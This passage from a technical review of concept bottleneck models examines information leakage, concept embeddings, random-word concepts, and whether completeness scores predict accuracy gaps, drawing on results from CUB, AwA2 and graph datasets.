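For example, with a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, raising a concept's score from −2 to 3 raises the unnamed variable by 2.5. If the covariance is zero, the correction does not change that variable. Marcou and colleagues note that the learned covariances may be too small for the update to have much effect.

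### Concept embeddings

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed concept embedding models in 2022 as an alternative to side channels. They argued that the unnamed units in a side channel belong to no particular concept, which makes the bottleneck harder to interpret and corrections less effective. Their design instead gives the extra capacity to the concepts themselves.

For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent". A small scoring function takes both vectors and outputs the probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor then receives the mixture

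ĉ = p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻.

Suppose that for one photograph, c⁺ for "black wing" is (0.8, 0.3), c⁻ is (−0.2, 0.5) and p is 0.1. The mixture is (−0.1, 0.48), which is close to c⁻, the "absent" vector. If a person reports that the wing is black, p becomes 1 and the label predictor receives (0.8, 0.3).

The network computes the vectors from the image, so they differ between photographs even when the concept is the same. Another bird with a black wing might have the "present" vector (0.8, 0.9), and the second number could reflect the shape of its beak. A correction switches from one vector to the other, but both contain whatever else the network has encoded about the photograph, so that extra information can remain after the correction.

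This design helps explain the flat removal curve in the previous section. With 16 numbers per concept, a model with all 112 bird concepts passes 1,792 numbers to the label predictor, and a model with only 28 concepts still passes 448. But extra capacity does not guarantee accuracy. In the robot task, the embeddings encoded unfamiliar feet in a form the label predictor could not use.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues simulate corrections during training so that the label predictor learns to respond to them, a procedure they call RandInt. At each step, each concept has a fixed chance, often 25%, that its predicted probability is replaced by the true value. For those concepts, the label loss then adjusts only the vector that matches the true value.

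### Concepts named after random words

If concept scores can contain so much besides their concepts, the concept names may hardly matter. Tapli and colleagues found this with concept lists based on random strings and Roman law. In their models, a linear label predictor could undo the concept layer and recover the image features. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* extends the finding to bottlenecks whose encoders learn from annotated examples. Its researchers replaced the bird concepts with phrases such as "bird pizza", made by putting "bird" before a random dictionary word, and had machine annotators mark which photographs showed each one.

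The worst case was VLG-CBM, a 2024 design in which a language model assigns each concept to particular species and an object detector looks for it only in photographs of those species. If "bird pizza" is assigned only to crows, only crow photographs can be labelled "present", so an encoder that learns the concept effectively learns to recognise crows. With random words as concepts, this model nearly matched the black box's accuracy of 76.7% while using only one or two concepts per prediction. When the researchers had the detector check every concept on every photograph, accuracy dropped substantially for both random and real concepts.

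One method takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder trained on a black-box network and uses a language model to name and annotate them. Using random words as concepts reduced its accuracy less than one would hope. The method has 278 bird concepts, just over half the number of image features (512). Earlier studies found that at about this ratio, an unrestricted linear label predictor can preserve black-box accuracy regardless of what the concepts mean.

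To limit leakage, the researchers capped how many concepts can contribute to a decision. A concept's contribution to a class is the absolute value of the product of its score and weight. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the smallest number of concepts that together make up at least 95% of the total contribution, averaged over images and classes. If five concepts contribute 5, 3, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total is 10 and the first three make up 9.5, so the count for that image and class is 3. During training, a stronger penalty on the weights lowers the average until it meets the cap.

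An older measure counted the nonzero weights for each class. In a task with three classes, a limit of five weights per class allows at most 15 concepts in the model. The newer measure allows a larger vocabulary, as long as few concepts matter in any one decision. This suits classes that vary a lot, such as pineapples, which may be peeled in one photograph and growing in a field in another.

On CUB, with a cap of 5 contributing concepts, the method reached 73.7% accuracy with its real concepts, three points below the black box. Real concepts outperformed random words at caps of 3 to 5, but the two performed similarly from about 10 concepts upwards. A bottleneck's accuracy at a loose cap is therefore weak evidence that its concepts are meaningful.

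The cap does not eliminate leakage. The researchers acknowledge that even with it, random words gave much higher accuracy than chance, which is 0.5% on CUB. This is expected because the cap limits how many scores matter, not what each score contains. Machine annotators may also respond to "bird pizza" consistently enough to pick out some visual feature, and any such feature can help separate species.

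### How much bypasses the concept scores on CUB?

A person who inspects a concept embedding model sees the probabilities, but the label predictor uses the vectors. To measure the difference, Saralajew and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier, or probe, to predict the species from the displayed probabilities alone. The bypass gap is the model's own accuracy minus the probe's accuracy:

| | Concept embedding, class-level labels | Concept embedding, per-image labels | Standard bottleneck, class-level labels | Standard bottleneck, per-image labels |
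|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy | 76.9% | 67.5% | 72.6% | 58.2% |
| Probe on soft scores | 69.7% | 52.2% | 69.0% | 57.2% |
| Probe on rounded scores | 69.5% | 38.8% | 68.5% | 52.1% |
| Probe on embeddings | 75.0% | 68.6% | – | – |
| Bypass gap | 7.2 points | 15.3 points | 3.6 points | 1.0 point |

The label predictor in the standard bottleneck receives only the concept scores, so a true bypass should be impossible. Saralajew and colleagues point out that this predictor was trained together with the encoder, while the probe was trained afterwards on frozen scores, which could account for part of the gap. A gap of a few points may therefore come from the method of measurement.

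The same problem could inflate the 7.2 points for the concept embedding model. But the probe on its embeddings beat the probe on its scores by 5.3 points with class-level labels and 16.3 with per-image labels. Both probes were trained afterwards, so this comparison avoids the mismatch in training and confirms that the embeddings contain species information that the displayed scores lack.

Rounding the concept scores does not guarantee that they are free of leakage. With per-image labels, the concept embedding model's rounded scores predict the species with 38.8% accuracy, close to the 37.5% achieved from the annotations themselves, but the standard bottleneck's rounded scores reach 52.1%. The standard bottleneck can carry information about the species only in its scores, so joint training may have forced that information into them, even changing which concepts the model marks as present.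 If a model marks "yellow breast" as present on every goldfinch, whatever the annotators recorded, its scores predict the species better than the annotations do.

### The case against leakage

Critics object that leakage makes explanations misleading. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from movement data. A high score for "increased tremors" might predict the disease very well even if tremors are only weakly related to it in the data, because the score also contains other evidence. A doctor who read the model's weights would draw the wrong conclusion about tremors. In their experiment with x, y and z, the weights likewise made x look more important than it was.

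The other main objection is that corrections can erase leaked information, as they did with machine-made concepts in the robot task. Saralajew and colleagues add that a label predictor learns what a score means from the encoder's output. If the score for "curved beak" really follows the overall look of the species, a person who examines the beak and corrects the score gives it a different meaning from the one the label predictor learned.

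Some critics also worry that leakage is unsafe, because leaked information can include accidental patterns that fail when conditions change. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this concern but sees it as a problem for neural networks in general.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's main argument is that a strict bottleneck cannot be accurate when the concept list is incomplete. He doubts that people will accept lower accuracy in return for interpretability, so he would let the missing information through in a way that keeps corrections effective.

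He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Suppose that the representation of each concept splits into a part that holds the concept, C̄_i, which a correction changes, and a residual part, R_i, which it leaves alone. Let R be all the residual parts together. The first condition is sufficiency:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

The residual parts must supply all the label information that the listed concepts miss. The second condition is localisation:

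I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i),

where "−i" means all the concepts except i. The part that a correction changes should add as much information about the label, given the rest of the representation, as the true concept adds given the other true concepts.

Suppose a label has four values that record whether P and Q are present. P and Q are independent, each is present half the time, and only P is on the list. A side channel that contains Q and nothing about P meets both conditions exactly, with 1 bit on each side of both formulas. If the side channel also contains P, it still meets the first condition but fails the second. The concept part for P then adds 0 bits because the label predictor can get P from the side channel, so correcting the concept part may not change the prediction.

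The second condition can be too strict when concepts interact. In the majority task with z missing, the ideal side channel contains exactly z. But x provides 0.5 bits about the label when y and z are known and only 0.31 bits when y alone is known, so the two sides of the formula differ and this channel fails the condition. The formula is best read as a loose guide.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective:

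L_int = average label loss after correcting every concept.

At each step, the model predicts the label a second time using all the true concept values, and training penalises mistakes in that prediction. This lengthened training by about 10% for a concept embedding model. A weight, λ_int, sets the importance of this penalty, and independent training is the limiting case in which the penalty outweighs the rest of the loss.

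He proves that minimising this loss leads to sufficiency. The lowest loss that a flexible enough label predictor can reach is the uncertainty that remains once it has the true concepts and the residual parts:

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so reducing the loss requires raising the second term, which is the left-hand side of the sufficiency condition. The proof assumes that a correction changes only the concept parts.

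No similar proof exists for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using a concept value where training supplies it is simpler than encoding it again somewhere else. He tested this on a network with no concept loss. During training, he overwrote 22 of its units with true concept values when computing L_int. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the units learned to predict their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%. This supports his hypothesis, but it also means a model can respond well to corrections while its displayed concepts are much less accurate than a normal bottleneck's.

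### The result on 22 bird concepts

The main test was the CUB-Incomplete comparison from the previous section, where a hybrid model with 500 unnamed units and this loss scored 73.3% and an independently trained bottleneck scored 47.6%. The hybrid predicted the concepts about as well, with an average AUC of 93.7% against the bottleneck's 93.9%, and was more accurate over the whole range of corrections.

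The same kind of hybrid had hardly responded to corrections without the new loss. Espinosa Zarlenga found that concept embedding models trained without RandInt also hardly responded. With the complete list of 112 concepts, all of these models responded at least somewhat even under ordinary training, so leakage seems to interfere most with corrections when the list is incomplete. Marcou and colleagues also found that the loss kept a model with 500 unnamed variables responsive, although Espinosa Zarlenga also co-wrote that paper.

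The loss works less well for models in which corrections destroy the leaked information. On Animals with Attributes 2 with nine concepts, it raised the initial accuracy of jointly trained soft bottlenecks above that of independent ones, but the jointly trained models became less accurate when the first corrections were made.

Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species to test whether the hybrid model used concepts the same way as the strict one. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, and a hybrid without the new loss shared only 2.0 with the strict model. This is good evidence that the large weights fall on the right concepts. It is weaker evidence about the other 500 inputs, whose small weights could add up to more than the top five. The cap on contributing concepts addresses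 this problem, and an NCC for the hybrid model would show how much of each decision the named concepts explain.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that partial explanations are still useful, and that even a strict model cannot fully explain its predictions when the concept list is incomplete. The second claim seems too strong for hard scores. A strict hard bottleneck's prediction, right or wrong, follows entirely from its listed concepts, so they fully explain how the model reached its answer even though they omit things about the bird.

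The result also does not prove that a model needs leakage to do well on this benchmark. Predictions from the true values of the 22 concepts can reach 84.9% accuracy, compared with the hybrid's 73.3%, so a strict bottleneck with a much better encoder could in principle beat the hybrid. The argument for leakage is stronger for Animals with Attributes 2, where even predictions from the true values of the nine concepts are far less accurate than the black box.

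### Do the scores rest on visible evidence?

Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign. But they argue that a concept score should depend on what a person would look at to check it, which the two conditions do not require. Localisation concerns where information sits in the model's representation, so the part labelled "yellow tail" can meet that condition even if the network predicts the tail's colour from the bird's head.

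The formal definitions of leakage have the same limitation. With class-level labels, a score for "yellow tail" that always matched the true value would show no leakage of either kind, whether it came from the tail, the head or the background. Similarly, we can't tell from the similar concept AUCs of the hybrid and strict models which part of the image their scores came from.

To test directly whether concept scores depend on visible evidence, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part named in a concept and measured how much that concept's score fell. In a concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the average fall was only 0.034, compared with 0.017 when they blurred a random area. Blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, even though the concept scores showed almost no reason for the change.

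Avoiding leakage through a side channel does not fix this, because a strict bottleneck can be as poorly grounded in the right part of the bird as a leaky one. The audit's most restricted model used small image patches, was trained on concepts alone and had no route around its concept scores. Blurring lowered those scores by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1. With class-level labels, however, blurring the head lowered them by 0.755, while blurring other named parts lowered them by only 0.135.

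The audit did not test corrections or include a model trained with L_int. The correction experiments supplied class-level values, so they do not show how well such a model would respond to a birdwatcher who corrects it from a single photograph.

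## Does a completeness score predict the accuracy gap?

Leaky concept scores and side channels can keep a model accurate on an incomplete list of concepts, so a low completeness score need not mean a large accuracy gap. Whether the score predicts the gap depends on how researchers computed the score. If they used the bottleneck model's own accuracy, the gap can be calculated from the score. If they used the annotations, another predictor or another model, the relationship has to be tested, and there is very little evidence on it.

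### When the gap follows by algebra

Suppose researchers score the concepts with the bottleneck model's own concept scores and label predictor, and use the black-box baseline as the reference. The formula of Yeh and colleagues then becomes

score = (bottleneck accuracy − chance) / (black-box accuracy − chance).

Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives

bottleneck accuracy − chance = score × (black-box accuracy − chance).

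Subtracting each side from (black-box accuracy − chance) leaves the gap on the left, because chance cancels:

gap = (1 − score) × (black-box accuracy − chance).

If the black box's accuracy is 90%, chance accuracy is 2% and the completeness score is 0.9, the gap is (1 − 0.9) × (90 − 2) = 8.8 points, so the bottleneck model's accuracy is 81.2%.

A completeness score of 0.9 can correspond to different accuracy gaps on different datasets. If the task had two equally common classes, chance would be 50% and the gap would be 4 points. If the black box reached only 50% on the original task, the gap would be 4.8 points.

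This formula can't fail, so finding that it holds on real data is no evidence that completeness predicts anything.

### Seven graph datasets

*GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) reports completeness scores alongside model accuracies for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, or whole networks such as molecules. The method sorts nodes into k clusters by their activations in the last layer that combines information from neighbouring nodes, and treats each cluster as a concept. A classifier, such as a decision tree, then predicts the label from the clusters. Its test accuracy is the completeness score, with no correction for chance.

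| Dataset | Completeness | Model accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.964 | 0.956 | −0.8 points |
| BA-Community | 0.678 | 0.990 | 31.2 points |
| BA-Grid | 1.000 | 0.952 | −4.8 points |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.949 | 0.955 | 0.6 points |
| Tree-Grid | 0.965 | 0.957 | −0.8 points |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 0.713 | 0.869 | 15.6 points |
| REDDIT-BINARY (discussions) | 0.967 | 0.899 | −6.8 points |

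The correlation of −0.95 between completeness and the difference comes largely from how the difference is calculated. The difference is model accuracy minus completeness, and completeness varies much more than model accuracy does. Subtracting one column of numbers from an unrelated one would also give a strong negative correlation if the subtracted column varied much more. The correlation between completeness and model accuracy is only 0.10.

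BA-Community has eight classes, six of which are positions in small house-shaped groups of five nodes. The other two classes cover the large random graphs to which the houses attach, and they contain 600 of the 1,400 nodes. Magister and colleagues believe that these 600 nodes dominated the clusters and left too few clusters for the houses, which is a plausible cause of the low score.

The completeness score also depends on the number of clusters. On BA-Shapes, it was 0.810 with five clusters, 0.964 with ten and 0.956 with fifteen. The small drop from ten to fifteen is consistent with the rule that extra concepts can't lower the ceiling, because the algorithm forms all fifteen clusters from scratch rather than subdividing the ten.

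Four of the seven scores are higher than the model's accuracy. Magister and colleagues define completeness as accuracy at predicting the "output label", which could mean the true label or the network's answer. If it means the true label, the clusters on BA-Grid classified nodes better than the network did. If it means the network's answer, a score of 1.000 shows that the clusters reproduce all of the network's answers, including its mistakes, so the real gap would be zero instead of −4.8 points.

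### When the score comes from somewhere else

A score computed from annotations can make a prediction that might turn out wrong. The natural forecast is

predicted gap = black-box accuracy − concept-only ceiling,

which is the concept-set term of the three-term split. Subtracting it from the measured gap removes the black box:

measured gap − predicted gap = ceiling − bottleneck accuracy.

The forecast is therefore right exactly when the bottleneck model performs at its ceiling. A better or worse black box changes both gaps equally.

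Scores based on a model's own answers, such as the closed form of Feng and colleagues, measure how faithfully a concept reproduces that model. They still limit how large the concept-set term can be. If a rule based on the concepts agrees with the black box on 80% of images, the two can differ in accuracy only on the other 20%, so the rule is at most 20 points less accurate. The best possible rule for the true labels is at least as accurate as this one. The concepts might also support higher accuracy than the black box, so the limit is one-sided.

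### The missing study

The obvious way to test whether completeness scores predict the accuracy gap is to build many concept lists of varying completeness for one dataset and one black-box model, then compare each list's score with its measured gap. A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no such study.

Some studies come close to testing whether a completeness score predicts the accuracy gap. Stammer and colleagues plot the gap between their models and a black-box teacher on six image datasets, but against the number of concepts rather than a completeness score. Their models match the teacher on most datasets, come within two points on two, and beat it on a set of flower photographs. Their method is designed to produce a small gap because it keeps adding concepts that explain the teacher. Espinosa Zarlenga compares versions of CUB with complete and incomplete concept lists, but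 two lists are too few to measure a correlation.

The robot task of Skirzyński and colleagues is the nearest thing to the missing study, with five concept lists and one black box at about 88%. They did not calculate completeness for these lists. A rough substitute is the standard bottleneck's accuracy after every concept has been corrected. The table uses it in place of the ceiling to predict the gap, and compares the result with the gaps of four models before any correction:

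| Concept list | Accuracy after correction | Predicted gap | Standard | Concept embedding | Probabilistic | Energy-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule's concepts, without elbows | 92.0% | −4.0 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Annotators' list | 85.7% | 2.3 | 10.4 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 14.0 |
| Words ranked by CLIP | 68.4% | 19.6 | 13.8 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| List by a language model | 64.1% | 23.9 | 15.3 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
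| Annotators' list, CLIP labels | 53.6% | 34.4 | 16.1 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 4.2 |

For the standard bottleneck, the measured gaps rise in the predicted order, but they span only 13 points, while the predictions span 38. The probabilistic model's gaps follow the same order over a much narrower range. The concept embedding model's gap shows no relation to the prediction, as expected, because its embeddings carry extra information from the image. The energy-based model has its largest gap on the second-best list.

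Even the perfect ranking is modest evidence. The three lists with machine-made labels used a different version of the standard bottleneck, so the ranking partly reflects the difference between human and machine annotation. Accuracy after correction also depends on the label predictor, which relied on leaked information for those three lists. The second and last rows use the same 12 concepts, but their corrected accuracies differ by 32 points.

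### Goodness of Concepts

Tapli and colleagues designed their entropy measure, Goodness of Concepts, to assess a vocabulary before anyone trains a bottleneck model, which is when a forecast of the accuracy gap would be most useful.

If c_k is the vision-language model's standardised rating of how well concept k matches an image, the 100 highest ratings give

p_k = exp(c_k) / Σ exp(c_j) and H = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

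and the measure is the average of H over all images. Lower values are better.

The values are easier to read as e^H, the number of equally good matches that would give the same entropy. If all 100 concepts match equally well, H is 4.605 and e^H is 100. If one concept is 3 standard deviations above 99 equal ones, H falls only to 4.27, but e^H falls to about 72. Small differences in entropy near the top of the scale can therefore matter, but they need careful checking.

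With SAIL, the vision-language model behind the figures quoted earlier, the measure works well on ImageNet100. The relevant vocabulary has an e^H of about 39, compared with 90 for the Roman-law terms. With CLIP, the entropies are 4.479 and 4.480, or about 88 equally good matches in both cases. This table shows the entropy of the Roman-law list minus that of the relevant list for all four models tested, so a positive number means that the measure chose correctly:

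| | ImageNet100 | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 0.844 | 0.186 | 1.428 |
| CLIP | 0.001 | −0.034 | −0.010 |
| FLAIR | −0.034 | 0.074 | −0.003 |
| SigLIP | 0.040 | 0.071 | 0.027 |

Tapli and colleagues describe a clear separation across all datasets and models. Their figures support this for SAIL and, more weakly, for SigLIP. In four of the 12 comparisons, however, the Roman law vocabulary scored better than the relevant one for photographs of birds, scenes or everyday objects. The relevant lists beat random strings in all 12, so the measure seems better at detecting random strings than real words about the wrong subject.

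The version that averages ratings within each class has similar problems. On ImageNet100 with FLAIR, it still gives Roman law the better score. On CUB, the published class-level figures for CLIP, FLAIR and SigLIP match the image-level ones to three decimals, which may be a copying error.

Tapli and colleagues also used the measure to clean up a list made of 75% bird attributes and 25% random words. When they removed the concepts whose removal lowered entropy most, 17.9% of the removed concepts were random words, compared with 13.7% when they removed concepts at random. But about 25% of randomly removed concepts should be random words. Until someone explains why the figure was only 13.7%, the experiment is weak support for the measure.

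### Does the entropy track accuracy?

They don't report a correlation between entropy and accuracy, but some of their other results are relevant. With SAIL and a nonlinear encoder, the random strings had higher entropy than the relevant concepts and much lower accuracy, so entropy ranked the two sets correctly in this extreme case.

Lower entropy should mean better concepts, but Places365 had lower entropy than ImageNet100 (3.077 against 3.660) and a larger accuracy gap. On Places365, the bottleneck model's accuracy was 35.4%, 11.9 points below the 47.3% of the linear classifier on the same image features. On ImageNet100, the gap was 5.8 points. These are only two datasets, and Places365 is the harder one.

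Comparing vision-language models on ImageNet100 gives another reversal. SAIL had by far the lowest entropy, but bottleneck models built with it were the least accurate with each of the four image networks tested. Tapli and colleagues warn against comparing entropies between vision-language models, so this result is evidence against using the measure to choose between them, but it does not refute the measure's intended use.

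Even within one dataset and one vision-language model, the entropy cannot determine the gap. Tapli and colleagues trained four versions of their ImageNet100 model, with and without a nonlinear encoder and with and without distillation, in which the bottleneck learns to imitate the linear classifier's outputs:

| Encoder | Gap without distillation | Gap with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3.3 points | 0.9 points |
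| Nonlinear | 9.0 points | 5.7 points |

All four versions used the same vocabulary, so its entropy was the same, but the accuracy gap varied tenfold. Any score computed from the vocabulary or the annotations alone can therefore, at best, predict the gap for one way of building the model.

### Ceilings and gaps side by side

This table shows the forecast's predictions for cases from the earlier sections. A prediction counts as successful if it is within 3 points of the measured gap.

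| Case | Ceiling | Bottleneck | Black box | Predicted gap | Measured gap | Successful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, hard scores | 100% | 51.3% | 99.3% | −0.7 | 48.0 | No |
| Trigonometry, hard scores | 75% | 77.8% | 98.5% | 23.5 | 20.7 | Yes |
| Trigonometry, soft scores | 75% | 98.4% | 98.5% | 23.5 | 0.1 | No |
| Dot, hard scores | 75% | 48.0% | 97.6% | 22.6 | 49.6 | No |
| Robots, rule's concepts without elbows | 93.0% | 84.5% | about 88% | −5.0 | 3.5 | No |
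| Robots, annotators' list | 86.8% | 77.6% | about 88% | 1.2 | 10.4 | No |
| CUB, class-level labels | 100% | 80.1% | 82.5% | −17.5 | 2.4 | No |
| CUB, per-image labels | about 37.5% | 58.2% | – | – | – | No |
| CUB-Incomplete, hard scores | 84.9% | 47.9% | 64.8% | −20.1 | 16.9 | No |
| AwA2-Incomplete, hard scores | 76.2% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 16.3 | 24.3 | No |
| CelebA, hard scores | 25%, if the attributes are independent | 24.2% | 26.8% | 1.8 | 2.6 | Yes, if 25% is correct |

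The row for per-image labels has no matching black box. However, the model's accuracy is about 21 points above its estimated ceiling, so the forecast accuracy gap would be too high by that amount whichever black box was used.

Only two of the 11 predictions succeeded, and the CelebA ceiling depends on an assumption that is probably false. In eight cases the gap was larger than predicted because the model was less accurate than its ceiling. Where the gap was smaller than predicted, the concept scores carried information that the true concept values lacked. These cases are not a random sample, and several come from tasks that researchers designed to make bottleneck models fail.

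### Predicting a change instead of a gap

Ceilings better predicted how much accuracy a model loses when its concept list gets worse. In the robot task, the annotators' list lowered the ceiling by 6.2 points and the standard bottleneck's accuracy by 6.9. The shortened lists of Marcou and colleagues lowered the ceiling by 23.8 points and the hard bottleneck's accuracy by 24.1 on AwA2. On CUB, they lowered the ceiling by 15.1 points and the hard bottleneck's accuracy by 21.8.

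A likely reason is that a model's other weaknesses are similar with both lists, so they mostly cancel when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. The match was worst on CUB, where the shorter list also left fewer concepts to compensate for encoder errors.

This method can also fail. In the parity example, losing a concept lowers the accuracy ceiling by 50 points but doesn't change the accuracy of a linear bottleneck, which was already at chance. On AwA2, the concept embedding model lost only 0.7 points after the same cut that lowered the hard bottleneck's accuracy by 24.1 points. Three comparisons are also too few to show how often the method works.

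### When prediction should work

For the ceiling to predict the gap, the bottleneck model must perform close to it. Theory and the cases above suggest four conditions:

- Hard scores. Soft scores can carry extra information, as in Trigonometry, and lift a model above the ceiling.
- Independent training. Rounding alone is not enough, because joint training can change which concepts the model marks as present. The training weights matter as well: in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, whether the same incomplete list cost accuracy depended on how strongly training enforced the concepts.
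- A flexible label predictor with enough training data. Otherwise a complete list can leave the model at chance, as in XOR.
- Accurate concept detection.

With hard scores and independent training, the label predictor receives the true concept values for every image whose concepts are all detected correctly. So the model's accuracy can differ from the label predictor's accuracy on true concepts by at most the share of images with at least one wrongly detected concept.

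That share can be large even when average concept accuracy is high. In the Sudoku task, it was about 25% with a concept accuracy of 97.5%. If 112 concepts were each predicted with 97% accuracy and the errors were independent, about 97% of photographs would have at least one wrong concept. The limit would then be useless, although redundant concepts might still keep the actual loss small.

A fifth condition, a black box near the task's limit, matters when someone wants to predict the gap from the score alone. For the dataset version of the completeness score,

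predicted gap = (1 − score) × (1 − chance) − (1 − black-box accuracy).

The last term is the black box's own error. If it is close to zero, the score and the chance level are enough to predict the gap. In CelebA the error was about 73 points, so the gap was less than 3 points even though the ceiling was low. Such a weak black box also suggests that the images may be too small or too few for an encoder to detect the concepts reliably.

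Trigonometry with hard scores comes closest to meeting these conditions and is the clearest success in the table, though it used joint training.

### What papers would need to report

Saralajew and colleagues recommend four additions to a model's accuracy: how well a simple classifier can predict the label from its frozen concept scores, how much label information its internal embeddings contain, how accurate a classifier on the true annotations is, and whether the concept scores depend on the right parts of the image. The accuracy on true annotations is an estimate of the ceiling. To test whether it predicts the gap, readers would also need:

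- the accuracy of a black box with the same image network, training images and test images;
- the accuracy of the most common label, which is the score of an empty concept list;
- accuracy on true concepts for both a flexible classifier and the model's own kind of label predictor;
- the bottleneck model's accuracy with hard and soft scores;
- the share of images with at least one wrong concept.

Papers would have to report these figures for several concept lists, including random ones of the same length. If they reported only the completeness ratio, readers couldn't tell whether a change came from the concepts or from the black box, and the kind of automatic correlation found in the graph datasets would be more likely.

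Researchers who compute the leakage measure from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* already do part of this work, because they train classifiers on the true values of progressively longer concept lists. They score these classifiers with F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, instead of accuracy. They could supply much of the missing data by publishing these intermediate results, along with the accuracies of a bottleneck model retrained on each list and of one black-box baseline.
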